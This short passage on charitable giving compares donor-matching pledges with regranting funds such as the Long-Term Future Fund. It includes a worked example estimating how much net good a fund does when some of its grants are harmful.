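Offers to match donations are a poor guide to quality. The Survival and Flourishing Fund pledges to match outside gifts to some recipients, sometimes two to one, but applicants choose whether to receive some of their funding this way. If other donors would have used up the pledge anyway, another gift brings in no extra money from the fund.

Donors can instead give to a regranting fund, such as the Long-Term Future Fund, the ARM Fund or the Founders Pledge fund that supported FAR.AI. Fund staff can ask for private budgets and compare many applicants. They can also find out why other funders refused a project, which gives some protection against the unilateralist's curse. However, donors to a fund can't use their own local knowledge or refuse projects they think are harmful. A gift to one fund may also free up its parent organisation's money for other grants that the donor didn't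 choose.

Past grants are the best evidence of what a fund will do. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) report, for example, covers 27 grants worth about $1.65 million. A donor could read such a list and mark the projects they would have refused. Suppose these received 10% of the money, and the donor thinks each dollar spent on them does twice as much harm as a dollar spent on the others does good. The fund would then do 70% as much net good (0.9 − 0.2) as it would if every grant were good. Giving directly would be better only if the donor, choosing alone and with less information, could expect to exceed that 70%.
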